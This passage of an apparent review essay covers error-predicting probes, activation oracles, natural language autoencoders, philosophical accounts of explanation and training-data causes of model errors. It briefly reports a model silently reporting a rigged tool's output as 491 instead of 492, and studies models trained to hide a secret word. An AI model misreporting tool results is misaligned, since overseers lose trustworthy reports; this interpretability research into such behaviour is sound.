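| Model and monitor | AUROC | First alarm comes before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
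| Apertus, length rule | 0.9990 | never | 3,276 tokens after it starts |
| Apertus, probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama, length rule | 0.9988 | never | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama, probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral, length rule | 0.9995 | never | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral, probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

In the three models, random alarms would precede 25%, 34% and 17% of the loops they flag. The Apertus and Llama probes clearly do better. The Mistral probe can detect a loop, but usually not before it starts.

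AUROC doesn't capture these differences because it uses only the riskiest token in each response, which usually lies deep inside the loop. Discarding all the other tokens removes almost every early warning but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Apertus probes at different layers all had AUROCs above 0.96, yet the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst. A probe chosen by AUROC can easily be one that warns late.

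Even the good warnings come with false alarms. Of about 3,650 responses in the Apertus test set, 116 looped. At the reported rates, the probe gives about 76 warnings in time and raises roughly 200 false alarms. On prompts from new sources, the Llama probe's share of early alarms fell from 59% to 20%.

A signal that appears before a failure is more likely to be its cause than one that appears during it, but it may still not be the cause. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after the point where a healthy response would have ended. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may therefore partly reflect how long the response has been running.

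### Putting activations into words

A probe answers one question that its designer chose in advance. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to answer open questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call these models activation oracles. (The name has nothing to do with perfect error prediction.) The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text has a positive tone. After the second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

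h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The bars mean a vector's length, so this adds a vector in v's direction with the same length as h. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations.

One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that used the models' internals named it 4% of the time. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle can't have copied it from there.

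Natural language autoencoders describe a network's activations without needing to be asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words, z, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the words alone. The training objective was to minimise the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

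In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its answer was correct arithmetic but an incorrect report of what the tool returned, so whether it counts as an error depends on the standard. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. If this is true, it is much closer to an explanation than a risk score is.

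### Is the description true, or just plausible?

These descriptions of the network's activity are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions get broad themes right more often than details, and that they invent specifics at a substantial rate. According to the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about Opus 4.6's input held up 64% of the time for themes and 24% for details. Anyone can check such claims against the text, but the claims that matter for explaining errors are about what the model was doing with the text, and those are harder to check.

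One check is whether a model given only the text does as well. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* on an earlier relative of activation oracles, using questions such as which currency a country has. Llama got 64% right from the activations and 64% from the text alone, while Ministral got 61% from the activations and 68% from the text alone. The model reading the activations could have reconstructed the text from them and answered from its own knowledge.

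Li and colleagues then trained only the target model on facts about invented people, and the describing model recovered none of them. When they trained only the describing model on the facts, it still gave up to 45% of them correctly, depending on the attribute, when describing a target that had never been trained on them. Lucky guesses account for some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. This is serious evidence against the methods they tested. The secret-word experiment suggests that broader training helps, but a description of an error still needs this kind of control.

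Another check is whether an oracle gives the same answer repeatedly. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each secret-word question. Overall, 46.6% of individual answers were right, but on the 19.4% of questions where at least eight samples agreed, 94.3% were right. This is a good way to filter out made-up answers, though an oracle could also repeat a plausible but false answer. Bauer and colleagues also trained their oracles further on narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

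A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders trained to reconstruct the activations of a small Qwen model, one started on sensible descriptions and the other on deliberately false ones. The first recovered 70% of the variation and the second 68%. But judged against the text, 7.6% of the first one's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word correctly, which may have carried much of the information. Plausibility is higher with larger models.

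The most informative check is to change something in the model. When its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation where the reward information was strong, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt the activation from both versions. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

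Even this evidence has limits. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model. In a similar experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

For the rigged tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a separate method to trace which features influenced the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, computed before the tool call, influenced the answer more than one for the tool's 92. This agrees with the describing model's account and makes it credible. They say the describing model is a black box and use its descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which seems appropriate.

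### Present or used?

Several studies find the right answer inside a network that gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value on 74% of trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate, compared with about 2% by chance. Orgad and colleagues used their error probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question. They take this to mean that a model can encode the right answer without giving it.

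The network's internal activity certainly contains the information in some form. But the probe learned to extract it by training on labeled examples, and the network may have no component that extracts it in the same way. The evidence is therefore not enough to claim that the model "knew the answer but didn't say it."

Experiments that change the activations or the text can test whether a probe that predicts errors also detects their cause. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect when an earlier step in a model's reasoning contained a corrupted value. Removing that value cut the share of cases in which the probes fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise by a corresponding amount. This suggests that what the probes detected wasn't necessarily what produced the wrong answers.

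*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that are important for a probe's output with features that are important for the model's output, on a task of judging statements true or false. Ablating features important for both changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number of features removed. Ablating features important only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features affected the probe's output far more than the shared features did. A probe can therefore use some of the same information as the model and still depend heavily on information that hardly affects the model's answers. Ablating the shared features mostly changed answers from "true" to "false" and did not make the model more accurate.

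Choosing layers by probe accuracy can also miss the activations that affect a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. At the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contain objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

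*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that several kinds of probe gave consistent results, but that the simplest identified the directions with the most causal influence. This probe takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that features with a known causal role also predict errors better than ordinary probes when the inputs change.

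With access to activations, researchers can also identify a layer and a token where information about the error is present. In the arithmetic example, suppose a probe could predict from the activations at one bracket that the network would multiply too early. Researchers would know where to start switching off parts of the network, but they would still have to run that test to find out whether anything at that bracket caused the error.

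## What an explanation must do that a prediction need not

Philosophers of science have long debated how predicting an event differs from explaining it. An influential early view held that the two have the same logical form, and the objections to that view make it fairly clear what an accurate error predictor can lack.

### One argument, before or after the event

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim treat this explanation as a logical argument:

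C₁, …, C_k and L₁, …, L_r, therefore E.

The Cs describe particular conditions, such as the hot water around the tube. The Ls are general laws, such as those for how much glass and mercury expand, and E describes the event. In a sound explanation, E must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true.

None of these conditions depends on whether E has happened yet. The same argument is an explanation if given after the mercury has dropped and a prediction if given before. Hempel and Oppenheim call this difference pragmatic. They also conclude that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. A burst tyre doesn't fully explain why a car turned over, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone.

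Hempel later allowed explanations to use statistical laws too. Under this version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, penicillin can explain a patient's recovery from an infection if most patients who take it recover. By that standard, some error predictors would explain errors. Suppose a network gets 90% of expressions with a certain bracket pattern wrong. If that regularity counts as a law, it explains the next failure on such an expression, because the failure was to be expected. A predictor that is right about only 30% of the expressions it flags would not explain errors by this standard.

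### Barometers, flagpoles and shadows

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming. If the link is regular enough to serve as a law, we can deduce the storm from the reading. But a fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, and the reading itself doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, a probe could predict errors from the unused activation t in the earlier example, although t had no influence on the answers.

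The flagpole is a problem because the law relating its height to its shadow can be used in both directions. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 30°, a 10-metre pole casts a 17.3-metre shadow, and the pole's height helps to explain the shadow's length. But the same law gives h = s · tan θ, so anyone who measures the shadow can derive the height. That derivation meets all four conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. In the same way, people can infer from the answer 105 that the model multiplied too early, but the answer didn't cause the model to do that.

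An argument can also include a premise that makes no difference to the outcome. For example, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so John Jones doesn't become pregnant. The logic is sound, but the pills are irrelevant because he wouldn't become pregnant without them either. An account of a network's error has the same fault if it cites a component that was active at the time but didn't affect the answer.

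Hempel and his followers couldn't rule out these examples by requiring explanations to cite causes, because they wanted to define causes in terms of regularities, and all three examples already contain a regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible reactions. One is that showing an event was to be expected is necessary for explaining it but not sufficient. The other is that Hempel was wrong about what explanations are for. On either view, predicting errors with a high AUROC isn't enough to explain them.

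### What would happen if something changed

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, proposes that an explanation is whatever lets us answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight wire with an even charge. At a distance r from the wire, the strength of the field is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

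where λ is the charge per metre and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the field around the actual wire, but it also shows that twice the charge would double the field and that twice the distance would halve it. Whether the wire is copper or iron makes no difference. On Woodward's account, this information about what the field does and doesn't depend on is what makes the derivation explanatory. The generalisation that provides it doesn't have to be a law of nature.

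This isn't yet enough to exclude the barometer. If its reading had been normal, there would probably have been no storm. Woodward therefore counts only the results of interventions. To test whether X causes Y, an ideal intervention has to meet three conditions:

- It is the only thing responsible for the change in X.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It isn't correlated with other causes of Y.

Turning a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions, and it doesn't stop the storm. The definition mentions causes, so it can't define causation in non-causal terms. Researchers can still use it without circularity to test whether X affects Y, because they can check how they changed X without already knowing the answer.

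Experiments on networks can easily break these conditions. Suppose researchers want to know whether one unit makes a model multiply too early. If they remove the unit's whole layer, they also affect the answer through other units. If they switch the unit off only on easy expressions, they will see fewer errors whatever the unit does.

The generalisation in an explanation must also be invariant, meaning it still holds under at least some interventions. Woodward's example of one that doesn't is "all the coins in my pocket are dimes". This generalisation stays true when the weather changes, but putting another coin in the pocket won't turn that coin into a dime. "The model is wrong whenever this unit is active" could be true in the same accidental way. To find out, researchers would have to activate the unit on an expression the model gets right.

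### Parts and what they do

A clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. For philosophers known as the new mechanists, such a result does not yet describe a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces this movement to several works, including one by Machamer, Darden and Craver from 2000. On their account, a mechanism consists of entities and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from set-up conditions to termination conditions. In protein synthesis, for example, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA. The process starts when the RNA binds to a ribosome and ends when the ribosome releases a finished protein. A full description covers every step in between.

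For the arithmetic error, the set-up is the expression and the model's first step, which gave 14. The termination is a higher logit for "Multiply" than for "Add". Switching off one internal unit changed the final answer to 147, so the unit is probably one link in the mechanism. The mechanism would also have to include what activated the unit and what carried its effect to the two logits.

Machamer, Darden and Craver avoid general theories of causation and rely on specific verbs such as "push" and "attract". For a network, these might be "copy", "add" and "suppress". Craver's later work borrows from Woodward's account. Combining the two seems sensible because interventions can test each link and the description of the mechanism connects the links.

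The new mechanists disagree about how much detail such a description needs. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of nerve impulses included channels in the cell membrane that open and close, but not the molecules that open and close them. Craver regards the model as only a sketch of a mechanism, while his critics think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Either way, descriptions stop at some level that researchers in the field take for granted. For a neural network, that level is normally its units and connections rather than the transistors in the chip it runs on.

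### A complete table of errors

Imagine a table with one row for every possible input to a network. Each row holds the network's answer and the correct one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the inputs of exactly ten tokens alone would fill 10⁵⁰ rows, so nobody could build the table, but it would be a perfect error predictor. The argument that it isn't a mechanistic explanation goes as follows:

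1. A mechanistic explanation of an error identifies the parts that produce it, so it implies something about what would happen if those parts changed.
2. Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still respond differently to the same internal change.
3. Two such networks have the same table.
4. So the table doesn't determine what would happen if a part changed, and it is not a mechanistic explanation.

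Two networks can make the same errors through different mechanisms. For example, networks A and B each receive a number x, which is 1 for expressions with nested brackets and 0 for all others. Each copies x into two units, h₁ and h₂. Network A computes 2h₁ and ignores h₂, while network B computes h₁ + h₂. Both multiply too early if the result is above 0.5. The result is 2x in both, so they make the same errors. However, setting h₁ to 0 removes the errors in network A but not in network B, where h₂ alone still gives a result of 1.

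One could object that the table can be used to answer questions about what would have happened. Its rows show what the network would have answered if the expression had contained a 3 instead of a 7, and changing the input is an intervention. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) makes this point about neural networks that predict how brain cells respond to images. These networks can predict how a cell would have responded to another image, so on one reading of Woodward they provide explanations. Chirimuuta leaves open whether Woodward would also require a model to make explicit how the response depends on the image.

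This objection is right and limits the conclusion. A table of errors can support an explanation of how errors depend on inputs, especially if someone finds a pattern in it, but not an explanation about the network's parts.

Another possible reply is to extend the table with rows for every altered version of the network. Even if the only alterations are switching units on or off, a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions. But the extended table would contain the result of every such intervention, so the argument above doesn't apply to it. If the extended table isn't an explanation either, there must be another reason.

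### An exact copy of the network

There is a much smaller object that gives all the same results, namely an exact copy of the network. Suppose its user also has the right answer to every question. To predict whether the network will be wrong, the user runs the copy and compares the two answers. To find out what would happen if a unit were off, the user switches it off in the copy. The argument that this is still not enough is about the user:

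1. The copy gives correct results for every input and every internal change.
2. It contains no information that the original network lacks.
3. Someone can have the original and all the right answers without knowing why it makes a particular error.
4. So someone can have the copy, and access to all those results, without knowing why either.

This case is real except for the unlimited supply of right answers, since anyone who downloads an open model has an exact copy of it. Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who point out that we know an artificial network's connections, the behaviour of every neuron and the network's whole training history, but still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works.

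A defender of Woodward can reply that the copy is not an explanation by Woodward's standard. His explanations contain generalisations, such as the formula for the wire, and people can see from the formula what doubling the charge would do. The copy's user only gets one result at a time. This seems the better reading of Woodward. If so, the copy is a counterexample only to a looser account, in which any device that gives the right results counts as an explanation.

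Experiments on the copy can eventually help its user understand the network, because they are easy and safe to run. But the user has to decide which experiments to run. In a network with 100,000 units, there are about 5 billion pairs of units to switch off for each input. The physicist David Deutsch makes this argument in *The Theory of Everything* about an imaginary oracle that predicts the result of any experiment. He argues that the oracle would replace laboratories, but that its users would still need theories. If it predicted that a spaceship would explode on take-off, they would still have to work out how to prevent the explosion.

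Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that an explanation can become more complex and still be an explanation. An event that follows from certain laws and facts still follows if we replace one of the laws with a long list of laws that together imply it, so the longer argument also explains the event. Their example is a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its rating follows from all its weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. A list of these therefore explains the rating in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense.

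Erasmus and colleagues argue that networks fit the mechanists' account just as well, with nodes and layers as the entities and signalling as the activity. They think complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They define interpretation as moving from one explanation to another that people can understand better. If someone wrote out the computation, the copy's user would therefore already have an explanation, but would still need an interpretation of it.

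Erasmus and colleagues are right that an account doesn't become false just because it is too long to read, and part of this dispute is only about what "explanation" means. But a full list of weights is defective even for a reader who could get through it, because it doesn't separate the weights that made a difference to the error from those that made none. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, but they think the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in that way.

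That may be true of a network's accuracy overall, but it is less convincing for a single error, which may depend on only a small part of the network. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that an explanation should include only what the event needed in order to happen. Exactly how a rock hit a window affects the pattern of the cracks, but an explanation of why the window broke at all can omit it. On this view, an explanation of a network's error should leave out whatever the error didn't need, even if readers have the patience and intelligence to follow a longer account.

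### Five requirements

These cases suggest what to add to an error predictor to make it a mechanistic explanation:

1. It names the specific wrong answer.
2. It refers to parts of this network.
3. Intervening on those parts changes the error as the account states.
4. It holds on new inputs.
5. It is simpler than the network.

A complete table of errors covers all inputs and lists each wrong answer, but it doesn't describe any of the network's parts and is far larger than the network. An exact copy of the network fails as an explanation only because it is no simpler than the original. Ordinary error predictors are usually simple enough, and they work to some extent on new inputs.

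An explanation should name the wrong answer, because "the model was wrong" and "the model answered 105" are different things to explain. 105 is wrong only according to the answer key, so a mechanism can explain why the network gave that answer but not why it counts as an error. Later experiments test whether proposed circuits give the same wrong answers as the full network, which is much harder to achieve than failing on the same questions.

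*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) argues that not all explanations are contrastive, meaning that some don't have to show why one thing happened rather than another. If a damaged component makes a network answer at random, the damage explains why most of its answers are wrong, but not why a particular wrong answer is 98. Requiring an explanation to show why a network made one error rather than another seems right for consistent errors but too strict for random ones.

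A mechanistic explanation must refer to the network's parts, but many philosophers also accept other kinds of explanation. Chirimuuta, for example, defends explanations that state which function a brain cell computes and why that function is efficient. Still, accurate prediction can't substitute for finding the parts. Nautilus reports a 2020 study in which Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data from a system whose workings they knew. Some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from the system's real features, and Engel says a model can have features the system doesn't have at all.

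Fewer people now dispute that interventions should change the error, though a real cause can fail a simple test. In network B, h₁ contributes to every early multiplication, but switching it off changes nothing because h₂ is enough. Woodward sets aside such cases, in which an event has more causes than it needs. Requiring the error to change "as the account states" handles this case, because a correct account of network B implies that the error will remain if either unit is switched off alone and disappear if both are. This requirement also excludes crude damage. Switching off half a network will usually change a wrong answer, but few accounts of the error would imply the particular answer that replaces it.

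How far an explanation must hold on new inputs depends partly on its purpose. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that people can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that a knee caused it by hitting the desk, without citing any law. Hempel replied that the word "caused" tacitly refers to a law about knees, desks and inkwells. If Scriven is right, then "this unit caused this error" can explain one error even if the unit never causes another. Woodward takes a middle position, requiring a generalisation to hold under some range of changes but allowing that range to be narrow. An account limited to expressions with exactly two nested brackets could therefore be a good explanation, as long as it states that limit and still works on expressions of that kind that were not used to develop it.

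Simplicity is the most contested requirement. Erasmus and colleagues would require it only for understanding, and Craver's preference for more relevant detail is also a reason not to demand much of it. There is also no agreed measure of how much simpler an account has to be. The best argument for the requirement combines the example of the exact copy with Strevens's point about irrelevance. If an error depends on every part of a network, the shortest true account may be about as complex as the network, and nobody will be able to give a mechanistic explanation in this sense.

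### Philosophers on mechanistic interpretability

Recent philosophical work on mechanistic interpretability arrives at similar standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as producing explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist in it), causal-mechanistic, and falsifiable. These properties cover most of the requirements about parts and interventions, but simplicity isn't one of them. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats it instead as a virtue of good explanations, which compress observations by using regularities in them.

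Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. On this view, the exact copy contains an explanation that its user doesn't yet have. Erasmus and colleagues have already pointed out the danger of taking such a view too far. If an explanation is simply a structure in the world, then every network has an explanation as soon as it exists, and asking for one is pointless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by asking how well an extracted explanation fits the network. They admit that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, roughly that people can understand the explanations networks contain.

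Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers should be continuing partners in this research to help clarify its concepts and improve its methods. The disputes over the five requirements partly support that view, because whether a circuit explains an error can depend on exactly what someone wants explained, which further ablations can't settle.

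### Does understanding cost accuracy?

Chirimuuta argues that in parts of neuroscience, models that predict well are bound to be hard to understand. One of her examples is decoders, programs that translate activity in the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An early decoder was based on the assumption that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction. It added up those directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron was firing. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see without doing the calculation that the cursor will move down and a little to the left. But the decoder was also based on the false assumption that the preferred directions are evenly spread.

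A later decoder used a recurrent neural network and moved the cursor to its targets faster, but its users couldn't describe how neural firing relates to movement. This makes it less intelligible by the standard Chirimuuta uses, which is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. She takes this standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who also deny that a perfect oracle would be a scientific theory. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2002) makes intelligibility depend on context, so a model can become more intelligible as scientists learn new methods.

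Chirimuuta doubts that this will remove the conflict. Even if researchers could write out the equation inside a trained network, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, so it would still be harder to understand. She concludes that understanding doesn't require a true description, and that simplified, partly false models often provide more of it. This contradicts Hempel and Oppenheim's condition that an explanation's premises be true.

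If the same conflict applies to errors, there may be no account of them that is both simple enough to understand and accurate about interventions and new inputs. Chirimuuta's evidence suggests that this won't always happen. She limits her claim to complex systems that scientists want to predict under natural conditions, and says that the early models did fairly well in simple laboratory conditions. Explaining one kind of arithmetic error is more like the laboratory case. The networks she discusses also modelled what the brain computes without representing its parts, whereas interpretability researchers are trying to explain the network itself and can alter any part of it.

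Good explanations of many separate errors might still leave people unable to anticipate a new kind of error. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explaining AI systems piece by piece fails to show how they work as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms.

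A partly false account of an error can still be good enough to explain it. For example, an account might ignore fifty units with tiny effects but correctly imply what happens when researchers switch off the three that matter most. The account is false as a full description, but it would be a poor explanation only if the omitted units changed the results it was supposed to account for.

### When prediction is enough

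For many purposes, none of these requirements matters. A company that wants to withhold doubtful answers needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the score doesn't identify what causes the errors. Some philosophers and scientists go further and hold that prediction is the whole purpose of a scientific theory, a view called instrumentalism. Chirimuuta mentions neuroscientists who propose to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control.

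Deutsch rejects instrumentalism, and his main argument for the practical value of explanation is the example of the exploding spaceship. The argument is weaker for networks than for spaceships, because further training can remove a network's errors without anyone knowing what caused them. Engineers can therefore sometimes repair a network with only a record of its failures and a way to adjust its weights.

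He also concedes that in weather forecasting, a perfect oracle might satisfy people almost as well as a theory. But he replies that real forecasts are imperfect, and that knowing the reasons for one helps people judge it. If tomorrow will be windy, it matters whether the cause is a nearby area of high pressure or a distant hurricane, because the hurricane calls for more precautions.

Error predictors are all imperfect and often get worse on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, a barometer predicts storms well until someone carries it up a mountain, where the reading falls because of the altitude. A person who knows why low readings usually precede storms can correct for the altitude, but someone who has only the record of past readings and storms will expect a storm.

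## Explaining errors by the task and the training data

We can explain why a network is prone to some kind of error by what training rewarded or what the training data contained, without looking inside the network. Such an explanation isn't mechanistic, because it doesn't refer to the network's parts, but it can give definite predictions about which inputs will cause errors.

### The pull of likely text

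Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, mostly text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this origin affects everything the models do later, much as human back pain partly reflects a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

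P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is regardless of the input. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for all other answers, and the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so common answers keep an advantage.

Suppose a coded sentence, correctly decoded, ends "a bridge of their owl". Suppose also that the network estimates that the coded letters fit "owl" 50 times better than "own", but that "own" is 1,000 times more likely to end such a sentence. The network will then give "own" 20 times the probability of "owl". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did write "own" when decoding this sentence.

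The code was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to undo and showed them an example. Some of the encoded sentences came from news articles. Others had unlikely words swapped in, and a third set consisted of those altered sentences with their words shuffled, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding procedure is identical for all three. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

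The researchers also predicted specific wrong answers, which most error predictors can't do. They replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one, such as "others" with "otters". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one.

How common the task is matters too. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. The difficulty of counting letters can't explain that. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. It did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, though, although 13 is by far the most common shift in the sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample, which is plausible but untested.

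### What reasoning models changed

Writing out the steps helps, but accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words, one letter at a time, after each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the answer's probability. Accuracy also tended to fall as the shift grew, except for a peak at the familiar shift of 13. GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic.

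OpenAI then trained o1 to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that an early version decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, but a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word began with "i", it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Even when it was equally accurate on both versions of a task, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare one.

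Factors other than a task's frequency in the training data also affect accuracy. In *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a test of nine ciphers, o1 solved 60% of the rot-13 problems but 79% of those using the Polybius square, even though *CipherBank* rates the Polybius square as harder and it is presumably rarer online.

All these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for language models than likely ones, so a model that decodes everything correctly wouldn't refute them. It would leave no errors to predict, though, and researchers would need harder tasks to see whether the effect persists. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to look for built-in preferences directly. The models receive random strings, which fit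 every shift equally well, so any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

### One word, decoded correctly and then misspelled

GPT-4's preference for likely words doesn't fully explain how it came to write "own". It may have decoded the letters wrongly, or decoded them correctly and then failed to output the result. McCoy and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a model computes the two factors in Bayes' rule separately.

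Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, asked Llama 3 8B to decode "jogjefm" letter by letter. The model correctly wrote i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel". Since every letter was correct, the error happened when the model combined them into a word.

To locate the model's preference for common answers, the researchers first asked it to guess each answer before showing it any coded text. They then converted each layer's activations on the real task into scores for possible answers and compared these with the guesses. Most layers' scores matched the guesses either on nearly every question or on almost none. The researchers also trained the model further on a few thousand examples, adjusting only one layer, and separately tried adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt.

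| Task | Original | Added instruction | One layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

None of the answer tokens in the test had appeared in the extra training, so the model can't have memorised them there. Retraining also helped less on multiplication, where every answer is about equally rare. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed and that its preference for common text caused the errors. The added instruction is good evidence for this on counting and acronyms, because it contains no information about the answers. The retraining is weaker evidence, since thousands of examples could also have improved the skill itself. A layer whose scores match the guesses doesn't necessarily cause the error. Two attempts to remove the preference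 by changing a single direction in the activations produced no significant improvements.

A full mechanism for "infield" would complete McCoy and colleagues' account rather than replace it, by showing how the model came to favor the common word in this case. It wouldn't explain why training produces such a preference or give any reason to expect the same weakness in a model nobody has examined.

### False statements from true training data

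Unlike "infidel", a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (if its replies are read as day and month). The correct date is in autumn.

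They prove that a model can be expected to produce such errors even if every statement in its training data is true. The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Mix valid statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random errors, and use the model as a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of the mixture that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors among the statements it produces satisfies

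err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

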